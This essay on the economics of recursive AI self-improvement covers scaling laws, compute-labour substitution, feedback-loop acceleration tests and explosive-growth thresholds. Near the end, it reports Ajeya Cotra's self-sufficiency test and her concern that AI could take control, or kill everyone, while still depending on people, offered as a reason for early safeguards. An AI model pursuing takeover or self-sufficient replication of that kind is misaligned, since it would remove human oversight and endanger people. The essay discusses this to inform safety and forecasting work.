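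### Whether skill at AI research carries over

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that even if the loop works well for software, it wouldn't quickly produce AI that is good at everything else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed thinks an AI company cut off from the world would keep raising its models' test scores without making them much better at real jobs.

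Reed thinks AI gets good at what it can practise, and for most jobs there is nothing to practise on. The internet has plenty of writing about negotiation, but very few complete records of negotiators at work. Training on it is like learning chess from commentary without seeing the games. Code is the exception because the text is the work itself.

Reed considers three ways round this. First, AI could learn from fewer examples, but that doesn't help if there are none. Second, it could practise in simulations, but the company would have to check a simulation against the real world to know whether it was right. Some facts, such as what customers will choose, don't exist until somebody offers them the choice. Third, the automated researchers could invent an AI that learns on the job as people do, but Reed argues that they would need a wide range of real problems to tell a good learning method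 from a bad one.

I think the third reply is the weakest of the three, because a company could test learning methods on thousands of unfamiliar games, proofs and programming problems, and nobody knows whether that range is wide enough.

ThetaEvolve's gains on problems it hadn't trained on are weak evidence against Reed's view, but the coding agents that solved the block task in simulation and then failed with real robots support it.

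Reed's argument is also weaker for the production stack than for jobs like negotiation. Electricity and silicon follow known physics and involve no human preferences, so simulators can model them much more accurately. Where simulators fall short, his argument gives the wider loop another way to reinforce itself. If AI improves only by doing real work, running chip factories and power grids would provide practice that research inside a data centre could not replace. Progress would then depend on how fast companies adopt AI and whether they share their records. Reed expects the owners of such data to have more bargaining power than they realise.

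AI's influence would then grow before its capability. A grid operator might have to let AI make decisions before it was good at them, because the AI could learn only by making them. But the operator could keep an engineer to approve or correct each decision. Her corrections would provide training data that automatic scores can't, and the operator would lose that data if it dropped the approval step to save money.

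### Which stages return a usable signal now

Research code provides the best training signal, and both Cursor and ThetaEvolve have used this kind of feedback to change a model's weights. Data centres also provide reliable scores, but with AlphaEvolve, Google used them to save computing power and did not update the model. Chip design provides useful scores when a simulator can check the result, as with AlphaEvolve's circuits, but the claim that AI gets better at chip layout with practice is still disputed.

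Robots produce usable training data on short tasks that a program can score and reset. For power, the evidence so far comes from calculations about grids rather than from operating them. Chip factories and mines collect plenty of sensor readings, but none of these cases shows a model learning from those readings. Full training runs give very valuable results, but they happen only a few times a year.

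Almost all the feedback that has improved models themselves, and not just their results, has therefore come from writing code. A company that trained its AI on the feedback now available from the AI's own work could expect it to program better and make computation cheaper, but would have much less reason to expect it to learn to run a chip factory.

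## How much capability does more compute buy?

A stage that returns chips, electricity or money but little training data speeds up AI progress only if more computing power, or compute, makes AI better. Whether it does depends on what a developer uses the compute for.

An AI company that doubles its stock of chips could train a larger model on more data, run twice as many copies of the same model, let each copy reason for longer, or let its researchers run twice as many experiments. Companies publish little about how they divide their chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for the final training of models, and the other 90% for experiments. Running models has since become a bigger part of research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models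 internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

### Training a larger model

A language model first learns by predicting the next word of a text, and its loss measures how wrong the predictions are. Some loss is unavoidable, because nobody can know exactly how a stranger will finish a sentence. The rest, the reducible loss, falls as a power of the training compute C:

reducible loss = k × C^(−α)

where k is a constant. If α is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts what remains by another 11%. Halving the reducible loss would take 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times.

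The gain from more compute depends heavily on the exponent α. *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (Kasy, 2026) traces these scaling laws to a 2020 study at OpenAI and gives exponents from a 2022 revision at Google DeepMind, 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for the amount of data. If a developer splits its compute optimally between the two, those values imply an α of about 0.15. Ten times the compute would then cut the reducible loss by 30%, and halving the loss would take about 90 times the compute.

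With either exponent, steady progress requires exponential growth in compute. A company that starts with one data centre and adds another each year has ten times its original compute after nine years, but the next tenfold increase takes another 90 years. Developers have avoided this slowdown by increasing training compute four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which gives a tenfold increase about every 18 months.

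A small cut in loss can still mean a large gain in ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. The slope estimated in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* implies a gain of about 15 points on this index for ten times the compute. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The estimate comes from comparing different models, so some of the 15 points may come from better methods introduced alongside the larger training runs.

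Whether 15 points per tenfold increase counts as a poor return depends on the scale used to measure capability. Ord gives the example of chess ratings, which are logarithms of a player's strength. When a program's rating rises steadily, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. No one has shown which scale best matches an AI's usefulness as a researcher, so the bend in a curve of capability against compute is weak evidence either way.

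Kasy thinks data is now a tighter limit than compute. A larger model can learn finer patterns, but with too little text it also learns accidents of that text and predicts new text worse. Chan and colleagues partly agree, reporting that the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. Developers have responded by having models attempt problems in mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer.

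### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

This kind of practice is reinforcement learning, and its returns may follow a different curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped one to the scores of large language models (LLMs):

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the score before this training, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 40%, with a ceiling of 70% and B equal to one. At C_mid it scores 55%. Ten times as much compute adds about 12 points, taking it to about 67%, and another tenfold increase adds fewer than three, taking it to just under 70%.

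Part of this flattening comes from the test. Its scores can't go above 100%, so the curve has to level off even if the model could keep learning harder problems.

It's also unclear whether real training has come close to the flat part. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on mathematics and on a mixture of mathematics and code. An S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute both fitted the results. On the straight line, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, while on the S-shaped curve the gains eventually run out. The two separate clearly only beyond the range of compute in the study. The leading developers have larger training runs that might settle this, but they have published very little about them.

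A model can also use more compute when it answers, by reasoning for longer or making several attempts. Suppose it solves a hard problem in 10% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, ten of them will include a correct answer about 65% of the time, and 44 will include one about 99% of the time. Repeated attempts are very useful for a programming problem, where a test can pick out the answer that works. They help less with a business plan, because a company has no such test to pick out the best of the 44 plans. Ord suspects that even unlimited compute, for both training and running models, might not make today's kind of AI good at work that can't be scored cleanly.

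Evidence on how far longer reasoning can replace training is old. In September 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* still relied on a 2023 study, from which it infers that one more point on the capabilities index has the same effect as 16–35% more compute for running AI researchers. Combined with the 15 points above, this would make ten times the training compute equivalent to roughly 9 to 90 times the running compute. That range is very wide, and the 2023 study predates the training of models to reason at length. Kasy accepts that longer reasoning has helped but argues that it can't overcome a shortage of data. His argument is strong for business plans but much weaker for code, where models can produce and check new attempts.

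### Can AI researchers do without more chips?

In the software loop, a company gains millions of AI researchers without buying any new chips. If every idea needs an experiment, most of those researchers will be waiting to use the same machines. How much this matters depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and research compute.

Whitfill and Wu consider a company whose stock of chips stays fixed. If σ is above one, careful thought can make up for missing experiments, and the loop accelerates as long as r is above one. If σ is below one, adding AI researchers can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. Progress could then keep accelerating only if each discovery made the next one easier, but in that case a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI's help. They find this implausible.

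The ceiling could be very low. One estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training a model. The table applies that share to research as a whole and shows total research effort, as a multiple of the original, if more researchers had to share the original chips.

| σ | Twice as many researchers | 100 times as many | Unlimited researchers |
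|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 4.6 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 1.3 | 20 | No limit |

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Their estimate is 2.58, the value in the last row, which means that when the price of compute halved relative to that of a researcher, companies used about six times as much of it per person.

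Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current model. Those experiments have become more expensive even though chips have become cheaper. If the price of a calculation halves while the largest model needs four times as many calculations, a full-size experiment costs twice as much. Counted this way, companies were spending a growing share of their money on the input whose price was rising faster, which suggests that they couldn't do without it. The same 27 observations now gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra researchers add nothing.

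The data are too poor to choose between these answers. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed every company always used a third as much for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The 90% estimate for the same company and year would put research at nine times training, though the two figures may define research differently. An error of the same size in every year wouldn't change the estimate of σ, but a ratio that shifted over the decade could change it a lot. The assumption also fixes the number of full-size experiments each company could run, so Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate near zero could be "badly wrong".

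The conflict comes from a disagreement about how better algorithms affect research. Eth and Davidson argue that they reduce the compute each experiment needs. If an algorithm made it possible to train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments that once needed a data centre. But suppose a company has enough compute for ten full-size experiments a year and then doubles the efficiency of its algorithms. It can now run 20 experiments at the old size, but its best model has also improved. If the researchers need experiments at the new model's size, they can still run only ten.

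A lot depends on whether small experiments reveal what will work in large models. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, learning from experiments a thousandth of full size gives a company a one-time thousandfold increase in the number of experiments it can run, but doesn't change the condition for an explosion. To change that condition, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that useful experiments kept shrinking relative to the largest model.

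They might also save compute in more ordinary ways. Eth and Davidson suggest catching bugs before a run starts, stopping a run as soon as its result is clear, or working on prompts and the software around a model, which need no large training runs. Eth and Davidson still halve their range for r, from about 1–4 to 0.5–2, to account for fixed hardware. Chan and colleagues go further and concede that if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves experiments out of its model, so a software loop would have to meet its conditions for acceleration even with plenty of chips.

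### An experiment that could decide

Ho and Whitfill suggested randomising researchers' computing budgets, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes randomising the amount of labour too. Because this would be expensive, it also suggests using AI labour in place of people, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

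The survey would be cheap, but the table shows why it might not settle much. Doubling the researchers raises effort by 20% if σ is 0.5 and by 30% if σ is 2.58, and few managers could judge that difference. With 100 times as many researchers, effort rises by 50% if σ is 0.5 and to 20 times its original level if σ is 2.58. A company can't hire 100 times as many people for an experiment, but it could run 100 times as many AI agents.

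The company would also have to test the teams' discoveries in much larger models. The estimate of 2.58 would be more believable if ideas from small experiments usually worked at full size. If they usually failed, extra researchers would need extra chips.

OpenAI's shift towards running coding models suggests that its managers think some chips do more for research by running an AI programmer than by running another experiment. But the share of chips used this way may have started close to zero, in which case it could still be small after growing 100-fold.

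### Algorithms that need larger models

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments on how far past software gains depended on growing compute. The experiments trained language models of different sizes to compare a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design and with a transformer without the improvements made since 2017. In small models, the improvements that help equally at every size added up to only a modest gain.

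Progress was faster in large models. For the first phase of training, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the study's estimates as 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest. Over five years, those rates would compound to about 8-fold and nearly 100-fold. A company with a fixed stock of chips might therefore get much less from its AI researchers than past progress in the largest models suggests.

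The paper illustrates the danger with a deliberately extreme formula, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. Suppose AI researchers raise A to 1,000. Capability stays at 10,000, because the company doesn't have enough compute to use the better algorithms. If it then raises T to 1,000, capability rises 100-fold. A software-only loop would stall under this formula, but a loop that also produced chips would benefit from the algorithms it previously lacked the compute to use.

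A more hopeful explanation for the faster progress is that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have them. They had little reason to look for methods that improve models of a fixed size, but AIs doing research with a fixed set of chips would have a strong reason to. Eth and Davidson raise a less hopeful possibility, that each increase in compute opened a new range of model sizes where discoveries were easy. Without further increases, the easy discoveries would run out. The historical record fits both explanations.

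### What scarce compute would change

If research depends heavily on compute, automating all the research at an AI company might bring a short burst of progress followed by a wait for chips. An accelerating loop would then depend on chip design, chip factories and power, which have longer delays. Sceptics would be right that better software could not remove this bottleneck, though the chip industry could still ease it year by year.

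Control of chips and electricity would also matter more. Kasy counts both, along with data and expertise, among the "means of prediction", and argues that whoever controls them decides what AI is trained to do. Governments could restrain AI progress by limiting compute, which is easier to count than ideas. Eth and Davidson warn that in a software explosion such limits would soon be out of date, and that governments would have to monitor AI companies' internal research and the models they use internally. Chips would still matter then, because the AI systems doing the research need them to run.

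More chips can extend AI's influence even when they no longer add much to its capability. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 4.6-fold increase in training compute would cut the reducible loss by 7%. Running 4.6 times as many copies would produce 4.6 times as much AI-directed work, if delegation stayed the same and customers had enough work for every copy.

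Customers probably have work for more copies of AI. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. An AI company short of chips might therefore earn more by running copies for customers than by running more research experiments. Each chip it moved from research to customers would increase AI's influence but slow the growth of its capability.

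## Can the combined loop sustain itself?

An AI company that moves chips from research to serving customers slows its research this year, but it may be able to buy more chips next year with the revenue. Better chips also make AI researchers cheaper to run, and those researchers may design even better chips. Because these loops strengthen each other, economists have to test them together.

This example uses invented strengths for two loops, software and hardware. When software gets 1% better, its monthly improvement rises by 0.7% and hardware's by 0.4%. When hardware gets 1% better, its monthly improvement rises by 0.6% and software's by 0.4%.

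Neither loop speeds up on its own. A growth rate is the monthly improvement divided by the level already reached, so if software's level rises by 1% and its monthly improvement by only 0.7%, its growth rate falls by about 0.3%. But if software and hardware both get 1% better, software's monthly improvement rises by 1.1% and hardware's by 1%, so software's growth rate rises and hardware's stays the same.

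Economists put the four strengths in a grid, or matrix, and calculate its largest eigenvalue. When the matrix is applied to one particular mix of hardware and software improvements, it keeps their proportions the same and multiplies both by this factor. Here that mix is 0.88% better hardware for every 1% better software, and the factor is about 1.05. The combined loop accelerates because the factor is above one.

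There is also a simpler test when both loops are below one. The pair accelerates if the product of the two cross-links is larger than the product of the two loops' shortfalls from one. Software falls short by 0.3 and hardware by 0.4, which gives a product of 0.12. The product of the cross-links is 0.16, so the pair accelerates. If each cross-link were 0.3, their product would be only 0.09, and the pair would slow down.

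A loop that only narrowly passes the threshold may still grow slowly. If software at first takes 12 months to double, and hardware improves seven-eighths as fast, software's doubling time falls to six months only after 20 doublings, which take nearly 15 years.

The example keeps its four strengths fixed, but in the published models they change as AI takes over more tasks, and further loops run through the rest of the economy. Forethought's rule of adding the r values is a special case in which every improvement feeds one shared pool of AI researchers. With β set to one, its two loops of 0.6 correspond to a matrix of four 0.6s, whose largest eigenvalue is 1.2.

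### How little automation might be enough

Forethought based its case for the three loops on then-unpublished mathematics by Basil Halperin and Tom Houlden. The two have since built a full model with Tom Davidson and Anton Korinek. Korinek now works at Anthropic's research institute but did this research at the University of Virginia. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson et al., 2026) treats the economy as a network of research sectors, where discoveries in one sector, such as better chips, make research in the others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research, which creates a second feedback loop. In the model, growth explodes if the two kinds of feedback together are strong enough to overcome the fact that ideas get harder to find.

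In money terms, the loop sustains itself if each dollar spent on running AI eventually brings in more than a dollar of output. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that checking this takes only three kinds of information: labour's share of income, how quickly returns diminish in each field of research, and what share of tasks AI does in each sector. They take the figures for diminishing returns from historical studies of research productivity. If AI does the same share of tasks in every sector, growth becomes explosive once that share reaches 13%.

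A simplified calculation shows how the threshold can be so low. Suppose AI does a share f of the tasks in every sector, and the supply of AI labour rises by 1%. Total effort in each sector then rises by f%. In the past, 1% more research effort has produced 5% more computation per dollar from chips and roughly 1% more efficient software, so the existing budget for AI labour buys 5f% more because of chips and f% more because of software. Output of ordinary goods also rises by about f%, once machinery and buildings have grown in step. If spending on chips keeps its share of output, the extra spending buys another f% of AI labour. So 1% more AI labour leads to a further 7f%, and the process sustains itself if 7f is above one, which requires f to be above about 14%. Research outside AI and chips, which this calculation ignores, would lower the threshold a little.

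Hardware research matters most because its returns have diminished slowly. In the simplified calculation, AI could cross the threshold by taking over 20% of hardware research and nothing else. If it took over only software research, it would have to take over all of it just to reach the threshold. A task in hardware research counts five times as much as a task in making final goods, though Davidson and colleagues put the ratio at about ten.

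Growth also rises steeply as automation approaches the threshold. If AI does 8% of tasks, an extra 1% of AI labour leads to another 0.56%, which leads to another 0.31%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. At 12%, the total is more than 6%. This fits the full model, in which automating 8% of tasks doubles the economy's steady growth rate. Davidson and colleagues report that in a simulation with complete automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere, output becomes infinite within six years.

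The low threshold depends heavily on setting σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at one, which means that enough AI work on some tasks can always make up for a shortage of human work on others. If σ is instead 0.5, and AI labour grows tenfold on each of the 13% of tasks that AI does, a further 1% of AI labour would raise total effort by only about 0.015%, compared with 0.13% before the tenfold increase. AI would by then have to be doing about 63% of all tasks to keep the loop at the threshold.

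Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that such bottlenecks are important, but show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Their disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is therefore mainly about the speed of automation. The historical evidence supports Jones and Tonetti. By their measure, machines have taken over nearly half of all tasks since 1950, which would have sped up growth enormously if σ were one. So 13% is better read as the threshold in an economy without weak links than as a forecast. Even in such an economy, growth near the threshold could take many decades to explode.

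### Automation without acceleration

At the 13% threshold, people still do 87% of the work, far from the complete automation that I. J. Good had in mind. He thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of the AI-testing group METR and eight co-authors, separates the idea of an explosion from that of complete automation.

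In its terms, research is automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. A company might still employ people to do automatable research, perhaps because regulations require it or because the company is slow to change. Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI systems alone can keep speeding up progress when outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, stop growing. The definition of an intelligence explosion is stricter and requires capability to become infinite within a finite time.

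A company could automate all its research without getting acceleration. With an r of 0.8, each doubling would take longer than the last, even though its AI researchers needed no human help. A network could also accelerate while people still did most of the work, as in Davidson and colleagues' model.

Forecasting that AI will be able to build its own successor is different from forecasting that progress will speed up. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. In a METR survey from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave 8%. The forecasts were made nine months apart by different people, so the difference in definitions may not explain the whole gap. But someone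 could consistently accept Clark's 60% and either of the survey's figures, because an AI system that can build its own successor needn't triple the pace of progress.

### One test for several models

The models in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* start from a single sum. A loop in which AI helps with research accelerates if

a + b × c > 1

Here a is the percentage by which a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency directly raises the pace of further improvement. It is usually well below one, because the easiest ideas are found first. The same gain also speeds up research through AI. It raises AI capability by c%, and each 1% gain in capability raises the pace of research by b%. If a is 0.2, b is 0.5 and c is 1.2, then a + bc is 0.8 and progress slows down. Each richer model changes part of this test.

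| What the model includes | When progress accelerates |
|---|---|
| Human researchers only | a is above one |
| AI that helps with research | a + b × c is above one |
| Limited staff, chips or data | The same, but b or c shrinks when one of these runs short |
| Separate skills for AI research and for other work | The same sum decides for research; other work also needs the benefits to keep carrying over |
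| AI that can improve only some algorithms | The sum also has to make up for the shrinking importance of those algorithms |
| Earnings that buy chips and data | The research loop and the money loops together are above one |

The fourth row is a mathematical version of Reed's argument that AI could get better at research without getting much better at other jobs. Suppose the sum for research is 1.05, but each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency reduces the share of later gains that carry over to other work by 0.1%. The sum for other work is then 0.95. AI research would speed up while progress on other work slowed down.

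The case in the fifth row produces growth spurts. If the low-level code that runs a model already gets 50% of the possible performance out of a chip, AI engineers can at most double its speed. A company's progress could accelerate rapidly while AI worked through such improvements, then return to its old pace. AI is likely to help most with work like this code, where results are cheap to check, and least with new model designs, which require expensive training runs to test.

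### How strong the research loop is now

To compare the second model with data, the paper rearranges its test as a product:

return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the parameter r, which the paper sets at one because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year and research effort appears to have tripled too. The third number comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, where ten times the effective compute adds about 15 points. So the loop sustains itself if gaining those 15 points also multiplies research effort by ten. With continuous compounding, that takes a gain of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise research effort at Anthropic by about 15%.

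There is almost no direct evidence on that gain, so the paper makes a rough estimate. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI clearly helped software engineers, and one well-known experiment found that it slowed them down. In April 2026, Anthropic staff surveyed for the safety report on Claude Mythos Preview said that AI made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The gain would have had to be nearly twelvefold to reach the threshold. The paper concludes that AI isn't yet driving a self-sustaining acceleration but that the feedback is getting stronger.

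The 9% is probably too high as an average. People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them, and a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2–4% per point. Researchers' work is also only one input to research. If their pay is a third of the cost and σ is one, making them four times as productive would raise total research effort by about 60%, or 3% per point.

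But an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. If AI gave no help over the first 8 points and a fourfold gain over the last 8, the recent return would be 17% per point, already past the threshold. Counting pay as a third of the cost would lower that to about 6%. It therefore seems reasonable to conclude that the loop is still too weak, but a change could easily go unnoticed.

The threshold is also uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists several estimates of how fast algorithms have improved. The last column of the table shows the result of the paper's test for each estimate, assuming research effort triples each year.

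| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | First phase of training, small models | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | First phase of training, largest models | 18% |
| 3-fold | First phase of training, used in the paper | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of making a model | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages of making a model | 7% |

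With the tenfold estimate, a 9% gain would be enough, but a 3% gain would not. With the small-model estimate, even a twelvefold productivity gain since early 2025 would have been far too little. Research effort may also be growing more than threefold now that OpenAI devotes much more compute to running coding models. If effort were growing fivefold while algorithms still improved threefold, the required gain would rise to 23%.

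### Adding the money loop

The estimate leaves out earnings, on the expectation that the economic loops will be slower. But these loops could strongly affect whether the combined loop sustains itself. Even if algorithms never improved, a bigger budget for training compute would raise capability, and the same budget pays for experiments and for running AI researchers.

Rough numbers in the paper's formula for the combined loop show how much money could matter. Suppose compute accounts for two-thirds of research costs and spending on chips rises in proportion to the company's budget. If each index point raises research effort by 9%, the research loop supplies a little over half of the strength the combined loop needs to sustain itself. Raising the budget by about 4% per point would supply the rest. If each point raises research effort by only 3%, the budget has to grow by about 7.5% per point.

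AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 are 16 points apart and were released more than a year apart, so at that rate revenue grew by at least 7% per point. If better models had caused all of that growth, a single company's combined loop could already be near the threshold or past it. But some of the growth came from new customers finding uses for abilities AI already had, and much of the money for chips came from investors. The calculation also assumes a company can buy as many chips as it wants at today's prices. The loop could still be stronger than the research estimate alone suggests, but it may need outside money or more human workers to keep running.

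For the economy as a whole, the link is much weaker so far. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. A loop that depends on national output would therefore gain very little from AI at present.

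### What agents contribute

Studies of AI agents show the research loop more directly than surveys of the people who use them. METR compared agents with people at speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train fastest. Human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Agents found their first gains much more cheaply, but their progress had nearly stopped by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements when given more money.

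If this is typical, adding more AI labour of the same quality soon stops helping, because the agents make the easy improvements but can't make the harder ones. That would weaken the loop in which cheaper AI labour leads to better algorithms. But the agents' results come from one run on one task, and the people were volunteers at a popular competition who may be unusually good at it.

The results on research skill are mixed too. Claude Mythos Preview generally did better than people on optimisation problems that gave them 8 to 40 hours, but the latest models still failed most complex debugging problems. Anthropic also compared its models' choices of the next step in a research project with its researchers' choices. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Choosing well between two next steps is part of what researchers call taste,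 though it is easier than thinking of a good project.

### The numbers nobody has

The most important missing number is how much research effort rises with capability, because whether the estimated 9% is meaningful depends on it. A company could measure this by randomly assigning research teams a newer or older model and comparing their results.

Another way to estimate it is from spending. A company that spends efficiently will devote a larger share to whatever adds more to its research, so the share spent on running AI researchers indicates how much they contribute. According to the 2023 study described in the previous section, one more index point is worth about 16–35% more AI labour. At the top of that range, running AI researchers would have to take up about half of all research spending for the loop to reach the 15% threshold. At the bottom, the loop would fall just short even if all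 research spending went to running them. AI companies don't publish this share, but if it were 10%, each index point would add only about 1.5–3% to research effort.

No one has directly measured how fast the benefit of better algorithms shrinks, how much an AI company's data contributes to capability, or how strongly output responds to better AI. The gain in capability from compute has been measured best, but using that figure for algorithms assumes that compute and algorithms are interchangeable. The evidence on small and large models contradicts this assumption.

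It is also unclear how much research would speed up with far more researchers. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that in the standard models, each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Going from 2,000 researchers to the 20 million that OpenAI's computers might support takes more than 13 doublings. Nobody has observed a research field grow that much in a few years, and at some point the new researchers would run out of separate things to do. The essay still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion, but argues that the usual case for it relies on an implausible extrapolation.

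### Why a measurement above one wouldn't settle it

Ord doubts that measuring a loop's present strength could show whether it will explode. The usual growth formula assumes that the strength is the same at every level of capability, so one good measurement would be enough to predict the loop's whole future. Without that assumption, what happens depends on the loop's strength at levels of capability that nobody has reached. A measured strength above one is only limited evidence for an explosion, and it helps to know whether the strength has been rising or falling.

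Growth can keep accelerating without ever becoming infinite. Suppose AI improves by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third, and so on. After a year it would be about 310 times as good as at the start, and its growth would still be accelerating. But someone who fitted the usual formula to the first three months would wrongly predict that it becomes infinite on a particular date.

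Ord's larger disagreement with the economists is about generation time, because their equations let each improvement help with the next one immediately. If each trip round the loop takes at least three months, at most 24 trips fit into the six years that Davidson and colleagues simulated. Doubling software quality on every trip would make it about 17 million times as good, an extraordinary but finite gain. Ord thinks that once the trips can't get any shorter, progress could plausibly continue at a fast but steady exponential rate before levelling off. In that case, the loop would pass the test for acceleration only while AI was still shortening the trips.

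The choice of capability scale, which Ord illustrated with chess ratings, is less of a problem for *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* because the capability index cancels out of its test. If Epoch doubled every score, ten times the compute would add 30 points instead of 15, but each point would add half as much research effort, so the total effort added would be the same. The scale matters more for claims that capability itself, and not just the efficiency of algorithms, is accelerating.

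Close to the threshold, small errors in the link strengths can reverse the answer. In the example at the start of this section, lowering the two cross-links from 0.4 to 0.3 moved the largest eigenvalue from 1.05 to 0.95. None of the real strengths is known that precisely. The generation time is easier to learn, since a developer knows how long its training runs take. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report it, both for the main training run and for the reinforcement learning that follows.

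## Can chips, power and robots be produced without people?

Whether AI production can do without people is a separate question from whether it speeds up, and the answer depends mostly on physical work.

### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed a test of whether AI is self-sufficient. People were arguing about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) already existed, and she wanted a milestone that was harder to dispute. AI passes the test if, after every human died, the remaining systems, with their chips, power stations, factories and robots, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely.

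To pass, AI would first have to avoid losing electricity. Robots would maintain the power stations, buildings and chips, and replace them as they wore out. AI could run more copies of itself on the same chips by improving its software, but those gains would eventually run out. Robots would then have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, print chips on them, and build new data centres and power stations. Over the centuries, AI would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials and protect itself against dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

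The ability to operate robots isn't enough for AI to keep production going without people. Suppose AI could operate every robot a power station needed, but the utility had never bought the robots and people still did the maintenance. If those people died, AI might lose electricity before it could build the robots.

Cotra sees this dependence on deployment as an advantage of her definition. She expects companies to race to automate once AI can do the work, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. She argues that if suppliers were slow, AI companies could buy or build other parts of the supply chain themselves. That would be hard with an electricity utility, which is subject to regulators, or with ASML, whose machines an AI company couldn't easily learn to make.

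Cotra chose this milestone partly because she studies whether AI could take over the world. AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself. But AI could take control while still depending on people for physical work, so she warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before adding safeguards.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In another essay for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes the stages on the way by asking how much an industry's output would fall if all its people stopped work. In farming, the answer has always been 100%. Tractors and combine harvesters make farmers far more productive, but would sit idle without farmers to run them.

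The table uses invented figures to show her three milestones, with 100 as the output of people and AI working together.

| | Output without people | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy: AI can just barely produce something alone | 1 | 40 |
| Parity: losing AI would hurt more than losing people | 35 | 30 |
| Supremacy: output would rise if people left | 105 | 5 |

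Chess has already reached supremacy, because a human partner can only slow a chess program down.

Cotra applies the milestones to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, factories and power. She thinks AI research is very close to adequacy and wouldn't be totally shocked if it had already reached it. That would be hard to tell, because no company would hand over its research to AI that could barely do it. She expects adequacy in research within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year.

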